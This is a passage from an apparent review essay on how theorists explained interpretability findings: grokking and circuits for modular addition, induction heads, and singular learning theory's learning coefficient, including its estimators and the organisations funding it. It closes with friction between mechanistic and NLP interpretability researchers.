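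The one-step encoder also had precedents. In 2010, Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun trained networks to approximate sparse coding. In 2018 and 2019, theorists proved that autoencoders with ReLU units can recover sparse codes if their weights start close to the true directions and the codes are random. O'Neill and colleagues had to explain why these results don't contradict their own theorem, which covers every code, not only typical ones.

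An engineer who uses compressed sensing chooses the measurements, while the toy model learns them and may ignore some features altogether. This raised largely new questions about when training makes features overlap, which features the model drops, and how much a network can compute while its features overlap. Nobody had previously used dictionary learning to extract thousands of nameable features from a language model's neurons, either.

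Researchers in the older fields have since taken up these questions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites the compressed sensing papers of 2006 alongside recent work on sparse autoencoders, and *Beyond SAEs* (2026) returns to sparse coding to find more consistent concepts. To analyse Anthropic's toy model, Ivanitskiy and colleagues had to prove a new theorem about the signs of the overlaps between vectors in evenly spread sets. They expect the theorem to appeal even to frame theorists who are not interested in neural networks.

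## How theorists explained the circuits for modular addition and induction

Anthropic's team designed its toy model of superposition to be simple enough to analyse. Theorists have also explained two mechanisms that interpretability researchers found in trained networks: a circuit that adds numbers by moving around a circle, and a pair of attention heads that continues repeated text.

### Addition on a circle

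Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small transformers on this and similar tasks. The networks soon got every training example right but failed on new ones. After much more training, their accuracy on new examples suddenly rose, which is known as grokking.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, using weight decay and 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It fitted these pairs quickly but needed about 10,000 passes through them before it could add new ones.

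The network places each number on a circle. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine. Later parts of the network combine the values for a and b with the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and its counterpart for sines. Each candidate answer c then gets the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

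The same method works modulo 5, where 2 + 4 = 1. At frequency 1, the numbers are 72 degrees apart, so 2 is at 144 degrees and 4 is at 288. Adding the angles gives 432 degrees, which is the same direction as 72, the position of 1. The scores are:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
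| Sum | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Modulo 5, frequency 1 alone gives the right answer the highest score, and adding frequency 2 increases that answer's lead from 0.69 to 2.5. Extra frequencies matter more modulo 113, where at frequency 1 the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Of its 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a single frequency.

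To test this interpretation, the team deleted frequencies from the network's outputs. The loss rose significantly when they deleted any one of the five frequencies and fell by 70% when they deleted everything except those five.

The team then checked saved copies of the network from earlier in training with two progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly before a sudden jump in performance. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept, and excluded loss is the training loss when they are removed. For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, excluded loss fell along with training loss, so the network was memorizing without the circuit. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall as the circuit formed, although the loss on new pairs barely changed. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only after that, when weight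 decay removed the memorized answers.

The measures were specific to this task, and Nanda and colleagues had to understand the finished circuit before they could define them. They also couldn't use the measures to predict when the jump would come. They took the idea of a progress measure from theory, where Boaz Barak and colleagues had introduced it in a 2022 study of how networks learn parity, which is whether a set of bits contains an odd number of 1s.

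### One algorithm or two

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the first algorithm the Clock and described a second, the Pizza, which other networks seemed to use. The Pizza averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles, and the average lies inside the circle. Its scores are the Clock's scores multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, where p is the modulus.

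This factor makes the Pizza algorithm weak when the two numbers being added are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. Modulo 5 at frequency 1, the correct answer to 3 + 3 scores 1, but the correct answer to 2 + 4 scores only 0.31. At frequency 2, the correct answer to 2 + 4 scores 0.81, so a network can use several frequencies to handle pairs that are weak at one of them.

Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza algorithm in transformers whose attention they had fixed at a constant. In one such network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the outputs for each of the three main circles, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. As they restored normal attention, networks switched rather sharply to the Clock. Many networks used neither algorithm. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task arranged their numbers in clean circles, as did 6% to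 12% of those with two to four layers. The first explanation may have been right about the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, but it doesn't describe every network that learns modular addition.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) disputed this correction in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They used tools from topology to compare hundreds of circuits, including a Clock network and a Pizza network that they downloaded from Zhong and colleagues. In both of these networks, the inputs to the hidden units formed the same disc, the shape expected from the Pizza. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. If they are right, the original account identified the right frequencies but misdescribed how the network combines the two numbers. But Zhong and colleagues measured different patterns in the outputs, so the two teams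 may partly disagree about how similar two computations must be to count as one algorithm.

### Explicit weights

The physicist Andrey Gromov derived a set of weights that solves the problem. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, used a network with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. A unit with frequency k receives

cos(2πka/p + φ₁) + cos(2πkb/p + φ₂),

where φ₁ and φ₂ are random shifts called phases. Squaring this sum produces, among other terms, twice the product of the two cosines. That product contains cos(2πk(a + b)/p + φ₁ + φ₂), which depends on the sum the network needs. If the unit's output weights have phase φ₁ + φ₂, the useful terms from many units add up, while the other terms have random phases and mostly cancel.

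The derivation assumes squaring units, but it extends the original observation by giving weights for any task of the form f₁(a) + f₂(b) modulo p, such as a² + b². Gromov found that trained networks reached nearly the same weights. These networks also grokked under plain gradient descent with no weight decay, whereas Nanda and Tom Lieberum had argued in an August 2022 Alignment Forum post that grokking requires regularization. Gromov cites that post, so at least one physicist was reading the forum. The explicit solution appeared in the same month as the paper by Nanda and colleagues.

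Gromov did not prove that training must find these weights, and he had no formula for modular multiplication, which networks can also learn. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) uses Gromov's setting, and *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends his solution to sums of many terms.

### The margin argument

Many other sets of weights would solve the task, including some without clean waves. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, explained why a network should learn waves. The margin is the right answer's lead in score over the best wrong answer, on the example where that lead is smallest. Scaling up a network's weights can increase the margin, so theorists compare networks whose weights have the same total size. Theorists had already proved that with a very small penalty on weight size, the network with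 the lowest loss also has nearly the largest possible margin.

Each hidden unit has three sets of weights, one for each input number and one for the output. Morwani and colleagues proved that a unit's average contribution to the right answer's lead over wrong answers depends on a sum over frequencies, where each term is the product of the three sets' strengths at that frequency. Suppose each set has a total squared strength of 1 and the phases line up. If all three sets use the same single frequency, the sum is 1. If each set splits its squared strength evenly between the same two frequencies, the sum is 2 × (1/√2)³, or about 0.71. A unit therefore contributes most when it uses a single frequency, as units in the trained networks do.

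The proof assumes squaring units, an unusual penalty on the weights and training on every possible pair. Because this leaves no pairs to test on, the proof can't explain grokking. It also describes the best solution, not how training reaches it. It made a new prediction, that all (p − 1)/2 frequencies should appear, which Morwani and colleagues confirmed in networks of the kind they analysed. They also extended the argument to parity and to other groups, where interpretability researchers had found similar structure. With ordinary ReLU units and a standard penalty, each unit came close to using only one frequency but didn't fully do so.

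For p = 113, the theorem predicts 56 frequencies, but the transformer used five. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) gave a reason for the difference in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They generalized the description of a unit in Gromov's and Morwani's papers to networks that learn their own embeddings. Such networks, and networks with more than one hidden layer, need a number of frequencies that grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their theorem, four random frequencies modulo 113 give at least a 50% chance that the right answer's score exceeds every other answer's by a tenth of the maximum score. For a modulus of one million, twelve frequencies are enough.

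This is the clearest case of interpretability researchers using the theory. They took a theoretical model of a single unit, tested it on deeper networks and transformers, and proved a new result that fits the original observation better. Funding also crossed between the fields, since NSF, the Simons Foundation and the US Navy's research office, all major funders of theory, supported members of Morwani's team.

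### Grokking as late feature learning

None of this explains why networks generalize so late. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) proposed that a network first fits its training data using the random features it started with, which is called lazy training, and learns useful features only later. If the initial features suit the task badly, the first solution fails on new examples.

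Their mathematics covers a two-layer network learning a quadratic function of D inputs. With fixed features, the network needs about D² examples to generalize, but about D can be enough if it learns features. With 100 inputs, that is roughly 10,000 examples compared with 100, ignoring constants. When the number of training examples is between these two, the network can memorize first and generalize later.

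The theory predicted that multiplying a network's output by a constant would change the delay, because a large multiplier makes training lazier. Kumar and colleagues tested this on the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. A small enough multiplier made grokking disappear, with no other change to the network. They also produced grokking without weight decay, in a network whose weights grew during training.

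That result counts against explanations that depend entirely on weight decay. In 2023 Vikrant Varma and colleagues had described grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one. Weight decay favours the generalizing circuit because that circuit gets the same result with smaller weights. According to Barez and colleagues, this account predicted two new effects, which experiments then confirmed. In one, ungrokking, a network that has learned to generalize goes back to memorizing after further training on a smaller dataset.

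Weight decay could be one of several ways to push a network out of lazy training, in which case both accounts would be partly right. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses a fast lazy phase followed by a slow drift towards the solution with learned features. But *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), which takes up the lazy-to-feature-learning account, still describes the causal role of weight size as unclear. Kumar and colleagues could not say exactly how much data or training time the change to feature learning requires.

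Learning theorists also returned to the problem in *Why Do You Grok?* (2024), which gives a generalization bound. The bound tightens as the number of examples and the margin increase, and loosens as the weights grow.

### From random weights to a single frequency

Several of these results describe what a network has learned by the end of training, or when it learns it, but not how a particular unit acquires its frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracks each unit from the start of training. A unit's random initial weights contain a little of every frequency, and the frequencies grow in parallel. The one that starts with the largest strength and the best-aligned phases grows fastest and comes to dominate the unit. In principle, a researcher could therefore predict a unit's eventual frequency from its initial weights.

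The proof assumes squaring units, very small initial weights and training on every pair. He and colleagues justified the first assumption with an experiment. They trained a network of 512 ReLU units to add modulo 23, then replaced ReLU with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with x² or |x| but fell to about 4%, no better than guessing, with x³. ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|, and the x parts cancel across many units with balanced phases, leaving something that behaves much like a squaring unit. The squaring units in the earlier proofs are therefore less artificial than they look.

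He and colleagues also worked out what the units compute together. For inputs a and b, the total score peaks at the right answer and has smaller false peaks at 2a and 2b. For 2 + 4 modulo 5, their formula gives, up to a constant factor, 1.5 for the right answer, 0.25 for the false peaks at 3 and 4, and −1 for the others.

With some pairs held back for testing, the network first memorized the training pairs and then generalized in two stages. In the first stage, the winning frequencies kept growing while weight decay shrank the others, and test loss fell sharply. In the second, weight decay slowly removed what remained of the others. The proofs assume training on all pairs and don't cover this experiment, so the explanation of grokking is less secure than the explanation of the frequencies.

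*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (October 2026) objects that breaking the weights into frequencies at the start of an analysis assumes that frequencies are relevant. It tries instead to derive the frequencies from statistics of the training data. Theorists were still improving the explanation for two-layer networks nearly four years after the circuit's discovery.

### How two heads continue a pattern

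Induction heads do something closer to ordinary language modelling. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, they let a model guess "Lovelace" even if the name never appeared in its training data. In general, they continue A B … A with B.

The induction circuit uses two attention heads in different layers. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again. The first head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Lovelace" also records that the previous token was "Ada". When the model reaches the second "Ada", the other head attends to the position with that record and raises the score of "Lovelace" as the next output. The second head is the induction head, although some researchers use the name for the pair. With only one layer, a head at the second "Ada" could attend to the first "Ada" but would have no record of which word followed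 it.

In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They trained models of many sizes and measured how much better each predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this advantage appeared abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, just as the induction heads formed. Models with one layer showed no such jump.

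The evidence was strongest for small models. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models greatly reduced in-context learning. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could see the previous token directly, one-layer models also showed the sudden improvement in in-context learning. This tied the ability to the formation of the heads as well as to their use in the finished model. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved. Something else that changed at that point could have caused the improvement, and in-context learning in a large model includes much more than copying.

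### How training produces the heads

Theorists then asked why training produces this mechanism. Alberto Bietti and colleagues (2023) generated texts in which most words follow fixed statistics, but the word after certain trigger words is chosen anew for each text. A model can predict that word only by looking back at earlier text. The researchers treated weight matrices as memories that link pairs of vectors, and analysed a simplified two-layer transformer with many of its weights frozen at random values.

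Their model learned the fixed statistics first and the induction mechanism more slowly. The analysis also predicts that the model first learns to copy a word to the output, then to search with the second head, and finally to record the previous token with the first head. This prediction is more specific than the observation that the heads appear suddenly. But the proof only covers training the parts of the mechanism one after another, whereas ordinary training changes them all at once.

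Gautam Reddy (2023) studied a small attention network trained to label an item that followed labelled examples in its input. The network could either memorize the labels in its weights or read them from the examples. By varying the data, Reddy found that the network was more likely to read them from the examples when there were many classes or when examples recurred within an input. A two-parameter model of the induction head reproduced these effects. A further simplified model explained the network's sudden improvement during training as a result of the parts depending on one another, so that improving one has little effect until the others work. Reddy matched these models to experiments but did not derive them from the full network.

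In 2024, Eshaan Nichani, Alex Damian and Jason Lee treated induction as one case of a larger problem. In their data, a hidden graph determines which earlier token each token depends on. They proved that the first layer's training signal is strongest between tokens that carry the most information about each other, which reveals the links in the graph. If every token depends on the one before it, the transformer learns an induction head. With other graphs, the first layer should attend to different earlier tokens, and it did in their experiments. This proof also assumes a simplified transformer trained in stages.

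*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) addresses the staged training and names the papers by Bietti's and Nichani's teams as examples of it. It proves that training on a minimal task keeps the weights of a simplified two-layer transformer in a simple form. In experiments, only three adjustable quantities ended up mattering, and they correspond exactly to an induction head. The paper then analyzes how the head forms, assuming that only those three can change. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) uses a Bayesian theory to study the related question of how copying heads emerge.

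### What one layer cannot do

In 2024, Clayton Sanford, Daniel Hsu and Matus Telgarsky proved that a one-layer transformer can do the induction task only if it is exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer that can do it. Telgarsky had earlier proved the result about sawtooth functions and depth.

The proof turns the network into a way of sending messages. Suppose Ann has a list of 1,000 bits and Bob wants to know one of them, but Ann doesn't know which. If only Ann can send a message, it must contain about 1,000 bits. Now suppose Ann puts her bits in every second position of a text, and Bob fills the gaps, with a marker just before the bit he wants and a 0 in every other gap. The text ends with another marker. A network that does the induction task outputs whatever followed the earlier marker, which is the bit Bob wants.

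In a one-layer transformer, each head takes a weighted average over the positions. Ann can work out her positions' contribution to each average and send it to Bob, who adds his own and finishes the calculation. If there are h heads and each outputs m numbers of q bits, her message is about hmq bits long. If the network works, hmq must be at least about 1,000, so the network has to grow in proportion to the length of the text. A two-layer network needs to grow only with the logarithm of the length.

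This proof applies to every possible setting of the weights, however the model was trained. The limit concerns model size, so a one-layer model could still handle short texts. The proof doesn't show which of the many possible two-layer solutions training will find, and the limit hardly constrains current language models, which have dozens of layers.

### Language models trained on real text

Interpretability researchers seem to have used the induction theories less than the work on modular addition. Much of the visible follow-up has been more theory. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) cites a 2024 mathematical analysis of induction heads but still says it is unclear when and why the heads form on language data. The theories were meant to answer that question, and a developer would need the answer to choose training data or decide how long to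 train.

An experiment in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) fits the theories' general picture. It traced induction heads to the training samples that influenced them most and found those samples spread evenly through training. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in the window where the heads normally emerge. Gradual progress can therefore lead to a sudden change without any special batch of data, much as the addition circuit formed gradually before accuracy jumped. The experiment doesn't test the order of steps that Bietti and colleagues derived.

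In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters represent numbers partly as positions on circles and seem to add them with a version of the Clock. Those models learned ordinary addition from text, along with many other things, so the margin proof and the analysis of competing frequencies don't apply to them. Kumar and colleagues could control grokking on handwritten digits as well as on modular addition, which suggests that their explanation applies more widely, though still to small networks.

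Theorems about tiny networks may be a poor guide to large ones. A language model has to store many circuits in the same weights, and none of these proofs includes that competition for space. Simon and colleagues, whose programme takes solvable cases as a model, also expect a failure in the other direction, with a theory of realistic networks breaking down in many small, handcrafted settings.

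## Singular learning theory as an import from algebraic geometry

The proofs about modular addition and induction each explain one mechanism in a simplified network. Singular learning theory is more general because it defines a measure of complexity that applies to any trained network. Sumio Watanabe developed it as a theory of Bayesian statistics, and about twenty years later people close to AI safety adopted it for interpretability.

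### From Watanabe's book to Timaeus

Watanabe defined the theory's central quantity, the learning coefficient, in 2001 and set out the theory at length in *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009). Some statisticians found the theory useful. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) cites work that used the coefficient or related quantities to choose between Bayesian models, including a study of how COVID-19 spreads.

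Most deep learning theorists did not take up singular learning theory. Daniel Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, told Filan (2024), in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, that hardly anyone outside Watanabe's group had studied the theory's account of learning in depth. Murfet's own group had been applying it to neural networks for three or four years.

In 2023 a summit brought people working on singular learning theory together with alignment researchers. That July, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel et al., 2023) proposed studying how structure forms inside a network during training, much as a biologist might explain an animal by following its growth from an embryo. Its main motivating examples were two Anthropic papers, one on induction heads and one on superposition. Jesse Hoogland, the first author, also wrote *The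 Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'*.

Timaeus, a research organization for this work, followed in October 2023. Its staff did not yet know whether it was possible to estimate the theory's quantities in large networks, or whether the theory's predictions held for realistic ones.

### When different weights give the same function

Statisticians call a model such as linear regression regular because changing any parameter normally changes the predictions. Neural networks are singular, meaning that some changes to the parameters make no difference. For example, doubling a ReLU unit's input weights and bias while halving its output weights leaves the network's outputs the same. Every ReLU network has this freedom, so Murfet finds it fairly uninteresting. The theory is more about the extra freedom that only some solutions have.

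Suppose a network multiplies its input x by a weight w₁ and then by a weight w₂, and the correct output is always 0. If x² averages 1, the average squared error is w₁²w₂². The error is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the perfect solutions form a cross. At the centre of the cross, either weight can change without raising the error, but not both at once. Classical theory assumes an error more like w₁² + w₂², a bowl with a single lowest point.

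Let both weights range from −1 to 1, and call a solution good if its loss is below ε. Good solutions fill a fraction πε/4 of the square for the bowl and √ε(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)) for the cross. At ε = 0.0001, that is about 0.008% for the bowl and 5.6% for the cross.

The learning coefficient λ describes how fast this volume shrinks as ε approaches zero. The volume scales as ε^λ, apart from logarithmic factors, so λ is 1 for the bowl and ½ for the cross. In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2, but in a singular model it can be much lower and varies from one solution to another. For example, if a network has ten parameters but the loss near a solution is a sum of only eight squares, λ is 4 instead of 5. Researchers call solutions with a low λ degenerate.

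Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as the number of extra bits it takes to specify a solution when the allowed error halves. A low λ therefore means a simple solution. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses this connection to extend the minimum description length principle to neural networks. The principle judges a model by how briefly it lets someone describe the data.

In a large network, the sets of equally good solutions can cross and touch in complicated ways. Watanabe handled this with a theorem from algebraic geometry that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. Near any point where these sets meet, the theorem allows a change of coordinates that turns the loss into a product of powers, like w₁²w₂², which makes the volume of the low-loss region easy to work out. This geometry describes how the loss depends on the weights, unlike tropical geometry, which describes the function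 that a ReLU network computes.

### When a Bayesian learner changes its mind

A Bayesian learner gives every setting of the weights a probability and updates it as data arrive. Let L be the average loss, measured as minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. After n examples, a setting counts in proportion to e^(−nL). Settings whose loss is much more than 1/n above the local minimum hardly count at all. A region's total weight is therefore roughly e^(−nL), with L now the loss at its minimum, times the volume of settings within 1/n of that minimum, which is about n^(−λ). Taking the logarithm and reversing the sign gives Watanabe's free energy formula:

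F ≈ nL + λ log n.

The learner puts most of its probability on the region with the lowest free energy. Simplicity matters most when data are scarce, because nL grows faster than λ log n.

Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.10 and λ = 5, and a complex one has L = 0.09 and λ = 50. With 10,000 examples, their free energies are about 1,046 and 1,361, so the simple solution is more probable. With 100,000 examples, they are about 10,058 and 9,576, so the complex one is more probable. The free energies are equal when 0.01n = 45 log n, at about 48,600 examples. Another 500 examples move the odds from even to about 90 to 1 in favor of the complex solution.

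Researchers call this kind of switch a phase transition. A commenter on Timaeus's founding announcement objected that people also use the term for any S-shaped loss curve, even though the shape doesn't identify the mechanism.

The formula omits smaller terms, which could change the result. In the example, if those terms favoured the complex solution by more than about 334, the learner would prefer it at every sample size, with no switch. Commenters argued about this in 2026 under *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a forum post that partly retracted an attack on theory. One critic guessed that networks with far more parameters than examples usually learn to generalize while the omitted terms are still larger than the ones in the formula. If so, λ would explain little about why they generalize.

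A defender replied that physicists use similar approximations successfully, and that only experiments can show where they hold. The critic thought rough estimates and solvable cases could also help show this. Neither gave figures for a real network, so the disagreement remains open. The critic also expected to prove, with Dmitry Vaintrob, a generalization result that does not use local geometry, but the proof was unfinished.

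### Gradient descent isn't Bayesian

Watanabe's theorems are about Bayesian learning, but developers train networks by gradient descent. Murfet told Filan that nobody had rigorously justified the step from Bayesian learning to gradient descent. Hoogland (2025) describes the strategy in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* as treating gradient descent as if it were idealized Bayesian learning, then checking the predictions on real networks.

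In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), Murfet, Jake Mendel and others made an early check on Anthropic's toy model of superposition. The paper gives exact coefficients (λ) for some ways of storing six features in two dimensions. A pentagon stores five of them, with λ = 7 and a loss of 0.0687, while a hexagon stores all six, with λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.0482. The coefficient rises by 1.5 because the hexagon fixes three more parameters, two for the new feature's direction and one for its bias. The free energy formula therefore predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon as data accumulate.

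Lau and colleagues reported that under gradient descent, the loss fell in steps while the coefficient rose in steps. This is what someone would hope to see if the two processes were related, but the model was small enough that its solutions could be listed by hand. The defender in the 2026 thread expected that Bayesian probabilities would turn out to govern much of what gradient descent does, and said that showing this was still future work.

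Another commenter pointed out that a bias towards certain solutions explains generalization only if those solutions are good. The defender largely agreed, saying that the theory shows very large models need not generalize badly but does not explain why they generalize well.

### Estimating the coefficient

Mathematicians know exact learning coefficients for only a few kinds of network. For the rest, Lau and colleagues proposed an estimator. It starts from the trained weights and takes a random walk nearby, in which each step combines gradient descent, some noise and a pull back towards the starting point. The estimate is

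(n / log n) × (average loss during the walk − loss at the start).

A direction where the loss rises like w² adds about ½ to the estimate, however steep the rise, because the walk moves less far in steeper directions. A direction where the loss rises like w⁴ adds ¼, and a completely flat one adds nothing.

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear units and whose true coefficients Miki Aoyagi had worked out. The estimator was accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters. They then trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with different settings. Higher learning rates and smaller batches gave lower estimates and better test accuracy, even though the training loss fell to zero in most cases. Classical measures that depend only on the architecture could not have distinguished these networks. But nobody knows the classifier's true coefficient,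 so the estimates are useful mainly for comparing networks with each other.

### Stages in the training of small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues tracked the estimate during the training of a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimate briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the model during each stage.

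| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and started to use position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads, the first half of the induction circuit, began to form |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model began to learn from context |
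| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

Most of these stages are hard to see in the loss curve. Unlike the progress measures for modular addition, this method doesn't require anyone to understand a circuit first, so an interpretability researcher could use it to decide where in training to look. Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages in runs with other random initializations. The match between the stages and changes in the model is only suggestive, because a researcher who searches each stage for something new has many chances to find it. Hoogland and colleagues call for further work to establish whether one causes the other.

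The estimate also fell during the third stage, although λ rises in the standard example of a Bayesian transition. A second transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, learned to fit linear relationships from examples in its input. Its estimate fell for most of training while it got worse at handling unusually large inputs. Many of its normalization weights went to zero over the same period, which would make other weights irrelevant and might explain part of the fall. The researchers consider a full explanation an open problem.

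### What individual attention heads specialize in

The same estimator works on one part of a network if every other weight stays fixed. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, applied it to each attention head in the same kind of two-layer model. A clustering algorithm given only the curves of these estimates over training sorted the heads into groups that matched what the heads do. In the second layer, heads with high estimates tended to memorize many common phrases, while those with low estimates followed simple rules such as induction or matching brackets.

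Two induction heads ended training with nearly the same estimate on ordinary text, but one had a much higher estimate on computer code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialized in patterns common in code. When they removed it, the model did worst on examples full of punctuation and special characters, as predicted. They also used the estimates to find a previously unknown circuit, in which heads in both layers combine to predict phrases.

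These results are the best evidence that the theory can help interpretability, because a measurement suggested what a part of the model does and a standard interpretability test supported that reading. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the estimates are accurate in transformers, but they think the estimates at least rank the heads correctly.

### Models with billions of parameters

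By the end of 2024, Timaeus had reported that some of its methods worked on models with billions of parameters. Researchers have since applied these methods to a language model with 6.9 billion parameters and a reward model with 9 billion. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers during training. Reward models often favour long, heavily formatted answers.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, tried to remove this bias from the 9-billion-parameter model. They estimated how giving more weight to each training example would change the model's benchmark losses, used those estimates to calculate weights that should reduce the bias, and retrained the model with them. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on questions where the wrong answer has the fancier style, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on questions where the right answer does, and overall accuracy barely changed. The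 model therefore relied less on style without getting better at judging answers. A more detailed target raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered the score on a second benchmark by 4.3 points.

The example weights also reduced the bias in models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, without being recalculated. This is the most practical result so far, but it supports the method more than the theory, because the calculation uses how losses vary together across nearby values of the model parameters. It doesn't use λ, and a similar calculation would make sense for a regular model.

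Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested the theory more directly in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They first identified a circuit of 26 components that helps the language model Pythia-1B close brackets, by removing and editing parts of the model without using any geometry. They then estimated the coefficient of all 144 attention heads and other components, using a different sampler. The ranking correlated fairly well (0.64) with how much the model depended on each component. On brackets in natural text, where they had not identified the circuit, the correlation was only 0.16.

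They also found that the standard estimator's random walk moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the estimator no longer measured the neighbourhood of the trained solution. A stronger pull towards that solution kept the walk close, but the result then depended almost entirely on the pull. This supports the critic in the 2026 thread who suspected that estimates of λ might not be close to its true value.

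When Ji and colleagues kept the samples where the predictions stayed the same, ordinary curvature, which statisticians can measure without singular learning theory, accounted for almost the whole estimate. The estimate also kept growing as they resolved flatter directions, so it didn't give a single value for λ. Across training, changes in a component's curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its importance. The correlation was still 0.50 when they used the typical component's importance instead, so most of the agreement came from a trend across the whole model.

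The standard estimator might be useful even if it measures something else. In the same experiment, it tracked when the model learned how far back the last unmatched bracket was, which none of the local measures did. The experiment covered only one model and one artificial task. Lau and colleagues also showed that the estimator can work on linear networks, where the true coefficient is known.

### Who uses the theory

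Ji and colleagues' survey of earlier work suggests that the field is small. It cites nine papers that estimate the coefficient or apply related methods to trained networks, and Murfet co-wrote at least eight of them. One reference list isn't conclusive, but this one is useful because it comes from a team outside Timaeus.

This group reads both literatures. Hoogland and colleagues, for example, cite Anthropic's circuits papers, Nanda's work on grokking and theorists' work on deep linear networks. Some of the group's papers have appeared at ICLR and ICML. Researchers outside the group also know about the theory. Hoogland and Murfet contributed to the review of interpretability's open problems by Sharkey and colleagues, and Simon and colleagues include singular learning theory in their overview of deep learning theory. But most of the visible applications still come from Murfet's collaborators.

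The forum author who softened the attack on theory used to suggest singular learning theory to mathematically inclined newcomers. The author now plans to recommend mean-field theory and Tensor Programs first, because those traditions have made predictions that worked in practice.

Funders have been more willing to back it. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that Timaeus researchers had joined members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team to form a nonprofit called Sequent, which later became Resolution. By then, Murfet had given up a tenured post to work on the theory. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is certain and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant also funds several other approaches to alignment. Resolution's founders expect singular learning theory to show when in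 training to intervene, but they say it cannot determine what behaviour to aim for.

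## What the separation cost, and what it may have saved

Interpretability researchers took up Watanabe's theory when it was about twenty years old. Mechanistic interpretability did not exist for most of those years, and people still dispute how much the theory helps, so it is hard to say whether the delay did any harm. Most claims about the harm done by the separation are just as hard to settle. The best-documented losses come from a separate gap, between mechanistic interpretability and NLP interpretability.

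### The quarrel with NLP interpretability

By 2021, when circuit researchers turned to language models, NLP interpretability was an established field. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace it to studies of grammar in neural networks from 2016. It had its own workshop from 2018 and its own track at the main computational linguistics conferences from 2020. Its researchers had already looked for concepts in single neurons, studied what attention heads do, and trained probes.

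When the newcomers began publishing at academic conferences, several of these researchers complained on social media. Yonatan Belinkov's complaint about five years of ignored work was one of the milder ones. Michael Saxon wrote about people who study language models but "don't meaningfully engage with" the computational linguistics literature. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year to "reinvent probing again". Yoav Artzi said one reported ability was probably not new and recalled a 2014 paper.

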